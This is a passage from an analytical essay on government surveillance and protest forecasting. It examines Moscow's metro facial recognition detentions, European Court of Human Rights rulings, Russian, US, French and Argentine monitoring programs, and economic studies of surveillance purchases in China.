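The published findings don't show that Geedge sold its predictive research abroad. It could perhaps do so later without installing new machines because, as Tong and Cai point out, customers receive new features through software updates. When a customer's system in one country identifies a server that people use to evade censorship, Geedge can already add it to blocklists in all the others. A predictive feature would be harder to spread, since it would need more computing power and a model that could handle local languages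 and politics.

### How widespread predictive surveillance is

In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, found that at least 75 of the 176 countries it examined were using AI for surveillance. Sixty-four used facial recognition, 56 used "smart city" platforms and 52 used "smart policing". Adoption was increasing in every region. The number is probably higher today, since the technology has improved a great deal since then.

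In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared international deals for facial recognition with trade in other advanced technologies. China was much more likely than other countries to export facial recognition. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists did not find the same bias towards these regimes in AI exports from the United States, or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

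The link with unrest suggests, but does not prove, that some governments buy facial recognition because they are worried about protest, since a political crisis could lead a government to spend more on security of every kind. A government that buys cameras during a wave of protests may want to identify people who have already marched or deter them from marching again, and neither purpose requires a forecast. Myanmar's purchase from Geedge also followed unrest. The pilot started the year after mass protests against the coup, although the equipment was for internet traffic rather than facial recognition.

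Carnegie's count also doesn't measure how many countries forecast protests. A country qualifies if its police use facial recognition to look for missing children or the drivers of stolen cars, and one city's cameras count as much as a national network. Smart policing is the closest of the three categories to protest forecasting because it includes software that predicts crime, but most such software is meant for offences like burglary. The index also does not separate lawful uses of surveillance from abusive ones.

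A count based on exports and camera contracts can miss forecasting as well as exaggerate it. EMBERS worked mainly from tweets, news and other openly available data, and needed no cameras or intercepted calls. A government could run a similar program on a few servers, or ask a commercial language model to predict protests, without buying recognizable surveillance equipment. Researchers who track such purchases would be unlikely to notice.

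Bahrain is sometimes cited as a government that went further. Thompson's Coda Story newsletter *Can Bahrain predict a protest?* described data provided by the news organisation The Markup about Geolitica, an American company, formerly called PredPol, that sold software for predicting where crime would happen. According to the data, Geolitica had used its software to show where past protests in Bahrain had taken place, as a proof of concept.

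Thompson wrote that this seemed to be only a demonstration, and that it was unclear who the potential clients were or whether a deal went any further. The data therefore do not show that Bahrain's government bought the software or even asked for the demonstration. Her suggestion that Bahrain "might be ahead of the curve" is a guess about where this could lead. The case is at the first level on the scale of evidence.

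A map of past protests can serve as a limited forecast, but only if the user assumes that people will gather in the same places again. That assumption often works for recurring protests, as the EMBERS baseline model showed, but the map would not show police when the next one will happen. It would also be of little help with a new movement that chose a different square, and organisers who knew about the map would have good reason to avoid the usual places.

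The evidence about Bahrain's other surveillance is much firmer. Thompson reports that 77 computers used by opposition leaders and human rights lawyers contained spyware made by FinFisher, a German company, at some point between 2010 and 2012. According to a Bloomberg report she cites, the authorities read activists' text messages during the 2011 uprising and used them against those activists in interrogations. The authorities had already identified the people they wanted to watch, so they didn't need software to predict who would protest.

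## Facial recognition and preventive detention in the Moscow metro

Moscow's police, like Bahrain's, already knew whom they wanted to watch. In 2022 they began using cameras in the city's metro to find and detain these people on days when they expected protests. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, counted at least 141 preventive detentions that year. For *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, a 2023 Reuters investigation, Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations.

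### From the ticket gate to the police

The metro photographs passengers as they walk through the ticket gates. Software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with those of people on a watch list. If two sets are similar enough, the system alerts the police. According to the people Masri interviewed, officers reach the passenger within seconds or minutes. One interviewee, a courier named Sergei Pinchuk, said police had a handheld device with about ten photos of him, apparently taken by metro cameras on different dates. If so, the system had kept a record of his earlier journeys.

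Moscow introduced facial recognition to catch criminals. During a trial before the 2018 football World Cup, the metro system held photographs of about 50,000 wanted suspects, and police detained 42 people at four stations in a month, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Arrests 42 Suspects*. The metro's system, Sfera, is now part of a city network with more than 180,000 facial recognition cameras, according to IPI, a press freedom group.

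The city says Sfera uses software from VisionLabs, a company owned by Russia's largest mobile operator. The metro has also used software from another Russian company, NtechLab, but NtechLab says that use had ended by 2022. NtechLab had earlier won $40,000 in facial recognition contests run by IARPA, the US agency that funded EMBERS.

Police could use this system against activists by adding them to the list. In some cases, police admitted that they had listed people because they had previously been prosecuted for protesting or for "discrediting" the armed forces, according to OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023). Police could also supply the system with photographs taken after an arrest. A woman whom the system flagged during the 2022 military draft said it had used a picture police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia uses facial recognition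 to hunt down draft evaders* (2022).

### From punishment to prevention

At first, police mostly used cameras to find protesters after a protest had ended. Such delayed arrests became common in 2020, when people in the Khabarovsk region protested the arrest of their governor. Police detained 121 people there after protests, almost twice as many as during them, according to OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*. Masri's review of more than 2,000 court cases found that cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021.

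After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began to act before protests as well. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* breaks down OVD-Info's count by date:

| Date in 2022 | Occasion | People detained |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May | Victory Day | 37 |
| 12 June | Russia Day | 43 |
| 22 August | National Flag Day | 41 |
| 22 September | The day after President Putin announced a partial mobilisation | 9 |

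The three national days account for 121 of the 141 detentions, or 86%. The total is a minimum, because it includes only cases that OVD-Info learned about.

All but one of Masri's interviewees understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 heard officials mention Sfera. Seven said police told them they were being detained to stop them protesting. At least 12 signed a document before release, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. Police held people for between 10 minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022) reports that officers told some people detained on Russia Day that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", and infers that police would have detained them whatever they did.

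Most of this evidence comes from the detainees and from what officers told them. The Interior Ministry and the Moscow mayor's office did not respond to Reuters. But the detainees' accounts are consistent with one another, and some detainees had videos or copies of the documents they had signed. The accounts are strong enough to put the metro system at the fourth level of the scale of evidence because they link camera alerts to individual detentions.

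### One detention from start to finish

Luba Krutenko, a 32-year-old architect, had been arrested twice for protesting. In March and April 2022 police came to her home seven or eight times to warn her against attending rallies. She stopped answering the door, and then the phone. On 6 May, when she returned from a holiday, officers were waiting on the platform outside her train carriage with another warning for her to sign.

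On 9 May, Victory Day, she entered a metro station, where two officers asked for her identity card. They told her that the camera at the ticket gate had recognised her and that she was on a wanted list, then took her to a police room in the station. About 40 minutes later, two more officers arrived, one with a machine gun, and took her to a police station.

When Krutenko complained that the police were violating her rights, an officer replied that people like her had none and called her a traitor. Another said that an anti-war protest was planned in the city centre that day and that police had a list of likely participants they were trying to keep away. They released her after about three hours and warned her that she could go to prison if she was charged again with protesting. She left Russia in September.

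### A calendar instead of a forecast

The police did not need software to predict when people might protest, because Victory Day is on the same date every year and the mobilisation was the main news in the country. OVD-Info found that police detained people on such "dangerous" days whether or not anyone had planned a protest. Chinese authorities also detain people around politically sensitive dates.

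Police appear to have treated a record of dissent as reason enough to hold people wherever they were going, so they did not need to predict what each person would do. A face match identifies someone but does not show where they are going. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, was on his way to an anti-war protest when police stopped him in May 2022. Others were commuting, and one man was going to the theatre with his wife and children.

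The software let police find people with less effort. Officers had made repeated trips to Krutenko's home, where she could refuse to open the door. At a metro station, they only had to wait for an alert. The cameras would make some mistakes, but officers could resolve most of them by checking identity cards. In an invented example, cameras that checked 5 million faces in a day and wrongly matched one in 100,000 would raise 50 false alarms.

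*Case of Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, describes how Russian police used a similar method 15 years earlier without cameras. A "Surveillance Database" alerted transport police whenever someone on it bought a train or plane ticket. It included Sergey Shimovolos, the head of a human rights group in Nizhny Novgorod. In May 2007 he bought a ticket to Samara, where opposition groups planned to rally on 18 May during a summit between Russia and the European Union. Police checked his papers three times on the train, then held him at a police station in Samara for up to 45 minutes. He had a return ticket for 16 May, two days before the rally. Police could track him through the database only because he had booked a long-distance journey, whereas facial recognition lets them find someone making an ordinary trip across the city.

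### *Glukhin v. Russia*

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. In July 2023 it ruled on the use of facial recognition in the Moscow metro, in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled by metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. The next day, police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on Telegram. The pictures did not name Glukhin, but police identified him within two days and arrested him in the metro on 30 August. He said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him.

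Russian law lets one person demonstrate without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that Glukhin's cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up, and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, because Russia gave no other explanation for how they had identified him so quickly. Russia had also defended the police by citing a decree on facial recognition cameras in the metro. If the court had insisted on direct proof, a state could defeat such complaints by keeping no records.

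On freedom of expression, the court found that Glukhin had demonstrated peacefully and without disrupting anything. His only offence was failing to notify the authorities, and the Russian courts had not given sufficient reasons for punishing him.

On privacy, the court treated the images as especially sensitive because they revealed his political opinions. It held that facial recognition requires a high level of justification, and live facial recognition the highest. It strongly doubted that Russian law was adequate, since the law seemed to allow the technology in any judicial proceedings and the government had cited no safeguards. But the decisive point was that police had used such an intrusive method over a minor offence that endangered nobody. The court found no "pressing social need" for it and said that using it against peaceful protesters could discourage others from speaking out or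 assembling.

The judges unanimously found violations of both rights and awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. They did not rule out all police use of facial recognition. In the article *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) interprets the judgment as requiring detailed rules and safeguards before police use facial recognition to identify protesters.

The case concerned identification after a demonstration, not prevention, so the Shimovolos judgment is more relevant to the 2022 detentions. It held that even a brief stay at a police station under threat of force was a deprivation of liberty, and that the Convention does not allow "a policy of general prevention" against people the authorities consider dangerous. Police may detain someone to prevent an offence only if the offence is concrete and specific. Detaining people because they had protested before would probably not meet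 that test.

Russia left the Convention system on 16 September 2022, but the European Court of Human Rights can still rule on earlier events and was still deciding cases against Russia in January 2026 (*Case of Shevchenko and Others v. Russia*, 2026). The court therefore has jurisdiction over the preventive detentions on the three national days, but not over the nine on 22 September.

A ruling may make little difference to the detainees, because Russia refuses to comply with the court's judgments even on events before it left the Convention. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits in Russia with OVD-Info's help, and had lost every first-instance ruling the group knew of by August 2023. *Glukhin* matters more as a standard for the countries that remain in the Convention.

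### Monitoring "protest moods"

Russia's internet and media regulator, Roskomnadzor, has also tried to anticipate unrest from what people write online. Files leaked from its office in the republic of Bashkortostan show that it was tracking protest sentiment by 2020, according to Meduza's *The hunt for ‘antimilitarism’* (2022). Regional staff looked for "hotbeds of tension" and compiled daily reports for the security services, the police and regional governments. They first counted negative publications about Putin, then worked through a fixed list of topics that included "anti-militarism" and religious conflict, though many sections were blank.

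A larger leak, from hackers who broke into a Roskomnadzor subsidiary, revealed plans to automate this work. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023) describes a proposed system called Vepr that would track "protest moods" and criticism of leading officials. It was supposed to find posts that might provoke a public reaction, forecast how they would spread and when they might become a threat, and pass the results to the security agencies. Russian Election Monitor's *Monitoring of the monitors* reports that the plans also included AI forecasts of where and when protests might take place.

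The regulator was far from able to do this. Its staff still did much of the monitoring by hand, and according to one internal email there were too few specialists. In January 2022 its neural network scored 72% on finding text about drugs but only 14% on finding text about the Islamic State group. Simple keyword lists did better on both, with 78% and 27%. Vepr, the forecasting system, was still only a proposal. The regulator planned to have it running by the end of 2024, but the files date from 2022 and can't show whether it succeeded.

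### Expansion since 2022

Facial recognition has spread beyond Moscow. NtechLab's chief executive said in October 2023 that the company's system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021, according to VSquare. Leaked Kremlin documents show an allocation of at least 11.2 billion roubles (about €111 million) for a national video surveillance system from 2024 to 2026.

Police also use the metro cameras against other groups. Argumenty Nedeli's *Facial recognition system helps detain 140 migrants in Moscow metro within hours* (2026) reported that police detained about 140 migrants within a few hours in August 2026. The migrants were on an official register, and police found them at a single station, according to Vechernyaya Kazan's *Interior Ministry uses new technology to find about 140 illegal migrants in metro* (2026). Police had used the same method, with a different list, for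 the preventive detentions of 2022.

It is unclear how often police still use facial recognition to preempt protests. OVD-Info had counted 141 preventive detentions by August 2023, the same number as for 2022 alone. Police may have used the method less in 2023, or fewer people may have reported it. Police also still use cruder methods. On 7 November 2026 they loaded 150 to 200 mostly young people into vans in central Moscow and called it a "preventive measure", according to Meduza's *Moscow police call a weekend sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026). Witnesses said officers took "anyone and everyone", which suggests they were not working from a list.

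### The effect on turnout

Nobody knows whether the metro detentions made protests smaller. OVD-Info recorded about 40 detentions on each of the three national days, in a city of about 13 million people. Detaining so few people could matter if they were organisers, but a large effect would have to come from other people's fear of the cameras. Some activists changed their habits. Yekaterina Maksimova, a journalist whom police had detained five times in a year, avoided the metro when she had to be on time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Digital Gulag’*.

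Some people kept protesting after being detained. Chernyshov handed out anti-war badges the month after police first stopped him, and in August Pinchuk hung a Ukrainian flag from a phone tower. Both later left Russia, so the pressure may have reduced protest by driving out some of the people most willing to take part. But Chernyshov said police had also shocked him with a stun gun, and Pinchuk said a detective had grabbed him by the neck. The effect of the cameras cannot be separated from that of violence, home visits and new laws against criticising the war.

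The system also depends on police knowing whom to look for. On 4 October 2026, young anti-war protesters unexpectedly joined an authorised Communist Party rally in Moscow, where the organisers counted 65 detentions, according to Meduza's *Young anti-war protesters turn a sanctioned Communist Party rally in Moscow* (2026). A law student who took part said she and her friends had met others at a metro station beforehand. Many of the protesters were students, and those with no police record may not have been on any list.

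## Monitoring for protest in Philadelphia, France and Argentina

Elected governments also try to anticipate protest. Police in Philadelphia have used social media posts by critics of AI data centres, France has tested cameras to detect trouble in crowds, and Argentina has assigned a new AI unit to predict disturbances. No public evidence links an AI forecast to a stopped protest in any of these places. French officials did ban many marches in October 2026, but organisers had already announced most of them.

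### The Philadelphia bulletin

In June 2026 The Intercept published a confidential police bulletin about opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. Sledge and Biddle (2026) reported in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* that the bulletin came from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Fusion centres, which spread across the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, share information among local, state and federal agencies.

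The centre's analysts concluded that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" data centres in the region. Among the posts they cited, one user wanted to "burn down" data centres, and commenters on a local Facebook post discussed a site that Amazon planned near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a possible target. Other posts are hard to take as threats, such as a blog that called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and included a cartoon of an old computer with arrows stuck in it. The analysts had only "medium confidence" in their assessment and no specific information about a planned attack near Philadelphia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026).

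The analysts also forecast protest, seeing "potential for significant pushback" against three proposed data centres. They listed signs that the threat was growing, including vandalism, calls for boycotts and protests, "more disruptive First Amendment activity" and extensive criticism of higher utility bills. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly, so much of the list is lawful. Much of it is also too common to help police find the few people who might start a fire. Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, according to a Gallup poll that Sledge and Biddle cite. The analysts gave no date or probability, so nobody can score their forecast the way MITRE scored EMBERS.

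The centre distributed the bulletin, marked "for official use only", through a national network of local, state and federal agencies. Its most obvious readers were the local police forces responsible for roughly 16 data centres around Philadelphia.

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officers "routinely" analyse publicly available information to identify threats to infrastructure, events and businesses. He said the assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat protected speech as criminal. Police did not cite a particular law when they explained the work. Gripp would not discuss the bulletin or say whether police were still following the debate about data centres.

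The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center's undated *Privacy Policy* is the nearest thing to a stated legal basis. It permits staff to collect information on a "threat to public safety" and commits them to 28 CFR Part 23, a federal regulation on criminal intelligence, where that applies. Staff may not collect or keep information about people solely because of their political views or their attendance at a lawful event. They may keep information about those views or that attendance if it is reasonably relevant to an effort to "detect, anticipate, or prevent" crime and is not the only reason for keeping the record. They may also hold an unverified tip for a year while they check it, even if it falls short of reasonable suspicion. A post about burning down a data centre would probably meet these conditions, but a complaint about an electricity bill should not unless someone connects it to a crime.

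The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2022) found no specific federal framework for police use of social media, only more general laws and policies.

The published accounts do not indicate that the analysts used AI. The analysts listed their sources as news articles, a journal article and reports from the Department of Homeland Security, so federal staff may have found some of the posts. Other American police forces have used or considered more automated tools. The Intercept (2025) reported that Los Angeles police received alerts about protests over Gaza from Dataminr, a company that scans social media. Dataminr defends this by saying that it passes on public information, much as a news service does. Truthout reported that Voyager Labs, which marketed its software to police in Washington, DC, claims to predict "extremism" from people's behaviour and contacts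 online. This sales claim is at the first level of the scale of evidence.

The Philadelphia bulletin led to no known arrest, ban or home visit. Opponents of data centres protested outside City Hall in September 2026, and the mayor set up a task force to report on the benefits and drawbacks of large data centres by the following June (Kariuki, 2026, *What's going on with AI data centers in Philly?*). The forecast of local opposition was correct, but anyone who read the local news could have made the same forecast.

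New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau also warned that rapid progress in AI might help cause "large-scale protests" and violent extremism within five years, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. That forecast is so vague that it is almost certain to come true in a city as large as New York. Pennsylvania's governor apologised in 2010 for similar monitoring, in which the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

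### The CIA's "three to five days"

The best-known American claim about predicting unrest dates from October 2016, when Andrew Hallman, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation, told a conference in Washington that the agency had improved its forecasts of social unrest "in some instances". He thought it could anticipate some cases "as near as three to five days out". IBTimes UK's *CIA using deep learning neural networks to predict social unrest* turned this into a headline about predicting unrest five days before it happens.

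Hallman described the method only in general terms. The CIA ran algorithms over large sets of open data and combined them with social science research on instability and coups, using material from the past six or seven decades. He did not name any event that the CIA had foreseen, give the number of false alarms or missed events, or say how a simpler method performed on the same cases.

Without those figures the claim means little, because a program that always predicted unrest within five days would often be right in a country where unrest is frequent. Hallman's "some instances" could also have been marches that organisers had already advertised. The article's suggestion that the CIA was forecasting American protests over police brutality was the reporter's guess, and nothing in Hallman's quoted remarks supports it.

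### What French cameras may detect

France has written rules for cameras that analyse crowds. A law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics allowed the authorities to run software on live footage from fixed cameras and drones as an experiment. A decree that August listed eight things the software could look for:

- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the direction of traffic
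- a person or vehicle in a closed or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a sudden crowd movement
- a crowd that is too dense
- a fire

When the software finds one of these, it alerts an operator, who decides what to do. The 2023 law bans facial recognition and any other biometric identification in this system. It also limits the experiment to sporting, recreational and cultural events that face a serious risk of terrorism or harm to people. A political march does not fall into any of these categories, so the law did not authorise police to use the software on one.

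The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck that out in April because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps then revived the experiment until the end of 2027.

The software detects events in all eight categories as they happen rather than forecasting them. At best, it can warn of a dangerous crush a few minutes before people get hurt.

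### The protests of October 2026

The French protests began in September 2026 at a secondary school in Créteil, outside Paris, over teacher shortages, run-down buildings and the algorithm that allocates university places. By 1 October the Interior Ministry had counted 222 blockaded schools. On 17 October trade unions and the yellow vests, a protest movement that began in 2018, joined the students, and the ministry counted 550,000 people at 110 marches. *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026) reports that organisers coordinated the day's protests using an online map, which police could also read, where anyone could mark a roundabout, toll booth or refinery.

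In this opinion piece, Mushro also writes that the French government used algorithmic cameras to scan crowds for "violent events", put spyware on organisers' phones and had apps taken down. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Police analysed a great deal of video. *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that opposes these methods, says the video came from street and shop cameras, drones, and thousands of clips that protesters posted themselves. Officers can compare a face with photographs in a national police file, which includes people who were never prosecuted. The group, citing the news organisation Disclose, says they did so up to a million times in 2024. Police also used a program called Système V to look for people who had looted shops on 17 October. *La police française utilise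 une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs* (Filankembo, 2026) says the program can search thousands of hours of footage for a person who matches a short written description. These methods identify people after the event, as Moscow's police mostly did before 2022. Their use is not evidence that cameras scanned the marches for violence as it happened, and violence as such is not among the decree's eight categories.

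In France, the law seems to limit live identification more than the technology does. Toulouse has tested algorithmic video software, and *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) quotes someone who was asked whether a camera could spot a known individual in real time if the law allowed it in an extreme case such as terrorism. The person answered that the technology was ready.

The claim about spyware in France is much weaker. Mushro's detailed evidence comes from Catalonia, where the research group Citizen Lab used forensic work to document spyware attacks on at least 65 people connected to the independence movement. Without similar forensic evidence from French organisers' phones, the claim about France is an allegation.

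In 2019 the code-sharing site GitHub removed an app belonging to the Catalan protest group Tsunami Democràtic after a request from Spanish police. In October 2026 French officials announced an "accord" with social networks and online marketplaces to remove content, according to La Quadrature du Net. Removing posts is less drastic than removing an app that people use to organise, but La Quadrature objects that the accord depends on the platforms' goodwill and has no basis in law. French officials made a similar request during the 2023 riots, when La Quadrature says platforms removed lawful videos.

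One French project may come closer to forecasting. Blanvillain (2026), in *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA*, reported that police were experimenting with AI to "prevent riots" by predicting crowd movements. Such predictions can help a commander on the street, but they don't forecast whether people will gather at all, and the fact that police are testing the method doesn't show that it works.

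### French bans without a forecast

French officials used ordinary powers to restrict protests in advance on a large scale. French law requires organisers to declare a march at least three days ahead, and the prefect, the state's representative in each department, may ban it if it is likely to disturb public order. On 22 October President Emmanuel Macron recommended against demonstrations in the coming days and said prefects should ban gatherings whose organisers lacked "legitimacy". The restrictions that followed covered dozens of towns, according to *Manifestations du 24 octobre* (Deleurence, 2026).

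The Lyon prefecture banned demonstrations across much of the city centre from 10 a.m. to 11 p.m. on 24 October. The Montpellier prefecture banned a march that a union had properly declared, imposed a curfew on unaccompanied minors and planned a day without trams. Paris police agreed a route with the unions on Thursday, then proposed a different one on Friday morning. Nine organisations blamed the change on the president's remarks. A civil liberties association and a magistrates' union asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to intervene urgently, arguing that a president cannot give prefects a general instruction to ban protests.

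The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, announced that 70,000 officers would be deployed on 31 October in response to a "very high" risk of violence, and the authorities again refused the route that the Paris unions had requested, according to Yaktu's *Le gouvernement mobilise 70 000 policiers pour encadrer les cortèges* (2026). Nuñez did not need AI to forecast violence, because crowds had looted shops two weeks earlier and organisers had announced the date.

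### Argentina's AI unit

In Argentina, the wording of a Ministry of Security order goes further than the French decree. Resolution 710/2024, which the minister, Patricia Bullrich, signed in July 2024, created a Unit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime using AI. Its tasks include patrolling open social networks and the dark web, using facial recognition to find wanted people in live camera footage, and applying machine learning to past crime data to predict new crimes.

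One of the unit's tasks is to analyse social media activity to detect potential threats, identify the movements of criminal groups or "prever disturbios" (foresee disturbances). The resolution does not define a disturbance, so the word could cover a riot after a football match or a peaceful march that blocks a road. In December 2023 the same minister had issued a protocol for clearing protesters from blocked roads, so her officials had an obvious use for advance notice of a blockade.

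The resolution put the head of the ministry's cybercrime directorate in charge of the unit and drew its members from the federal police and security forces. It named no forecasting product and set no standard of accuracy. It shows what the ministry wanted in 2024, but not that officials bought software, predicted a protest or acted on a prediction, so the forecasting task is at the first level of the scale of evidence.

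Argentina's monitoring also has a weaker legal basis than the French cameras. The French parliament voted for the Olympic experiment and set limits and an end date. Argentina's Congress did not vote on the resolution, which a minister can widen or withdraw alone.

The three cases differ as follows:

| | Philadelphia | France | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Possible attacks on data centres, and opposition to them | Crowds, looters and announced marches | Crime in general, including "disturbances" |
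| **Data** | Public posts, news and federal reports | Camera and drone footage, police photographs, organisers' declarations | Social media, cameras and crime records, under the resolution |
| **Legal authority** | The centre's own policy and general federal rules | Olympic laws for algorithmic cameras, public order powers for bans | A ministerial resolution |
| **AI forecast of protest** | None mentioned | Reported experiment on crowd movements | Assigned as a task |
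| **Preventive action** | None shown | Bans, curfews and changed routes, with no known link to AI | None shown |

### Public safety and lawful assembly

Police have ordinary reasons to want notice of a large gathering, such as diverting buses, keeping a road open for ambulances or stopping two hostile groups from meeting. A forecast about an event can help with all of this without naming anyone who will attend.

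The French protests are good evidence that protest can turn violent. After the marches of 17 October, people looted shops in several cities and set fire to the town hall in Limoges, and both protesters and officers were injured, according to Yaktu's *Le gouvernement mobilise 70 000 policiers et gendarmes avant le 24 octobre* (2026). In the United States, AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* (2026) summarised Guardian reporting on a series of violent incidents linked to anger about AI. The Philadelphia analysts therefore had reason to think that somebody might attack a data centre, even though most of their examples were weak.

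Better forecasting might not have prevented the damage in France. The government had warned of violence before the marches of 17 October, as Euronews' *Journée de colère* (2026) reported, and it deployed 60,000 officers that day. But it had no way to stop a minority from looting while half a million other people marched.

Talking to the organisers sometimes worked better than a ban. The prefecture responsible for Marseille first banned protest gatherings in every town in its area with more than 10,000 people. After discussions with the unions, it allowed a march in the city that avoided the main shopping streets, and it dropped a plan to suspend public transport for 24 hours. This dealt with the risk to shops and traffic while still letting people march. In Montpellier, the authorities stopped the trams as a precaution, which itself disrupted travel.

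The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York that is critical of surveillance, has written that social media can help police prepare for public events if they use it narrowly and have no less intrusive option. For a declared march, police usually do have one, because they can ask the organisers about the route and the expected turnout. The case for monitoring is stronger when two rival groups plan to confront each other and neither will talk to the police.

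Monitoring is difficult to keep narrow. In July 2026 a fusion centre in Orange County, California, sent police a bulletin about council meetings on Flock, a company whose surveillance cameras have met local opposition. The centre had found "no specific and credible threats", but it still encouraged police to look for suspicious activity, such as "excessive clothing" and "unusual questions or behavior", according to Koebler (2026), in *Cops Warned to Look for ‘Suspicious Behavior’ From People Opposing Flock*. Its list of risks to public safety included rival demonstrations and an overcrowded room, which are reasonable to plan for, but also media presence, coordinated chanting and speakers who refuse to give up the podium when their time runs out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026). Such a list might well deter residents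 who read it from attending.

The Brennan Center argues that police monitoring generally discourages lawful activity, and does so most when it targets political speech. The Congressional Research Service reported suggestions that some police agencies avoid regularly analyzing public posts because it could look like spying and discourage free speech. In Argentina, Mariela Belski of Amnesty International warned in 2024 that people would censor themselves if they suspected that the security forces were reading everything they posted. These are informed predictions rather than measurements of how people behave.

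The evidence is firmer on what can happen to people who do protest. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court*, a 2024 report based on court records and interviews, found that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas had used data from protest surveillance against activists. Defendants often could not learn how police had collected the material or who had handled it, which made it hard to challenge. Someone deciding whether to march therefore has to consider that they could be prosecuted later, even if police do nothing on the day.

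Official warnings can add to that uncertainty. In September 2026 the US Justice Department warned people that they risk prosecution if they further a foreign power's goals in any public activity, including demonstrations, without notifying the government. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, connects the warning to President Trump's claims that China was behind opposition to AI, although the department named no particular protest. An opponent of a local data centre can't easily know whether delaying it would also serve China's goals. People still protested at Philadelphia's City Hall that month despite the earlier police bulletin, but nobody counted those who decided not to go.

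## Whether surveillance reduces protest

Nobody can count the people whom surveillance deters from protesting, so researchers compare protest levels in places where the police have more surveillance equipment with levels in similar places where they have less. Much of this research is about China, where local governments bought equipment at different times and the finance ministry keeps a database of the contracts.

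Many studies of repression don't measure protest. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism* (Earl, Maher and Pan, 2022) defines repression as action that is meant to make activism harder or riskier, or that has that effect. Under this definition, researchers can document repression without showing that it reduced protest. The review covers 192 studies and includes repression by local police, companies and powerful individuals as well as by authoritarian governments, according to Scientific American.

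Most of the evidence also concerns surveillance in general. Only one of the main studies of China, an analysis of social media posts, tests how well anyone could forecast a protest. The others examine police purchases, budgets or detentions.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy more facial recognition, and whether those purchases reduce later unrest. The same four economists wrote the study of international trade in the technology.

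The researchers used GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news articles, to find 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. GDELT classed these as protests, demands or threats. The researchers also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial recognition companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system to cover at least 30 million people.

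The economists compared prefectures, units of local government between the county and the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, the number of police contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the study's averages, about 18 extra events in a quarter led to about 0.7 of an extra contract. The standard deviation for unrest is this large because a few prefectures have so much of it. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

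Unrest and purchases could still have a common cause, such as a new police chief who provokes protests and also favors new technology. The economists therefore looked for unrest that depended partly on chance differences in the weather. Suppose workers in two cities are angry about the same pension cut, but a thunderstorm keeps them indoors in one city. The storm has nothing to do with police budgets, so if police in the dry city then buy more facial recognition, the protest there is probably the reason.

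They began with 18 weather measurements and used LASSO, the method behind one of the EMBERS models, to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather helped predict unrest mainly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and was a poor predictor by itself. Using only the unrest that the weather explained, they estimated a larger effect on purchases, of about 0.38 standard deviations. That figure may be too high, because it depends on how a computer randomly divides the data, and the median across 100 random divisions was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

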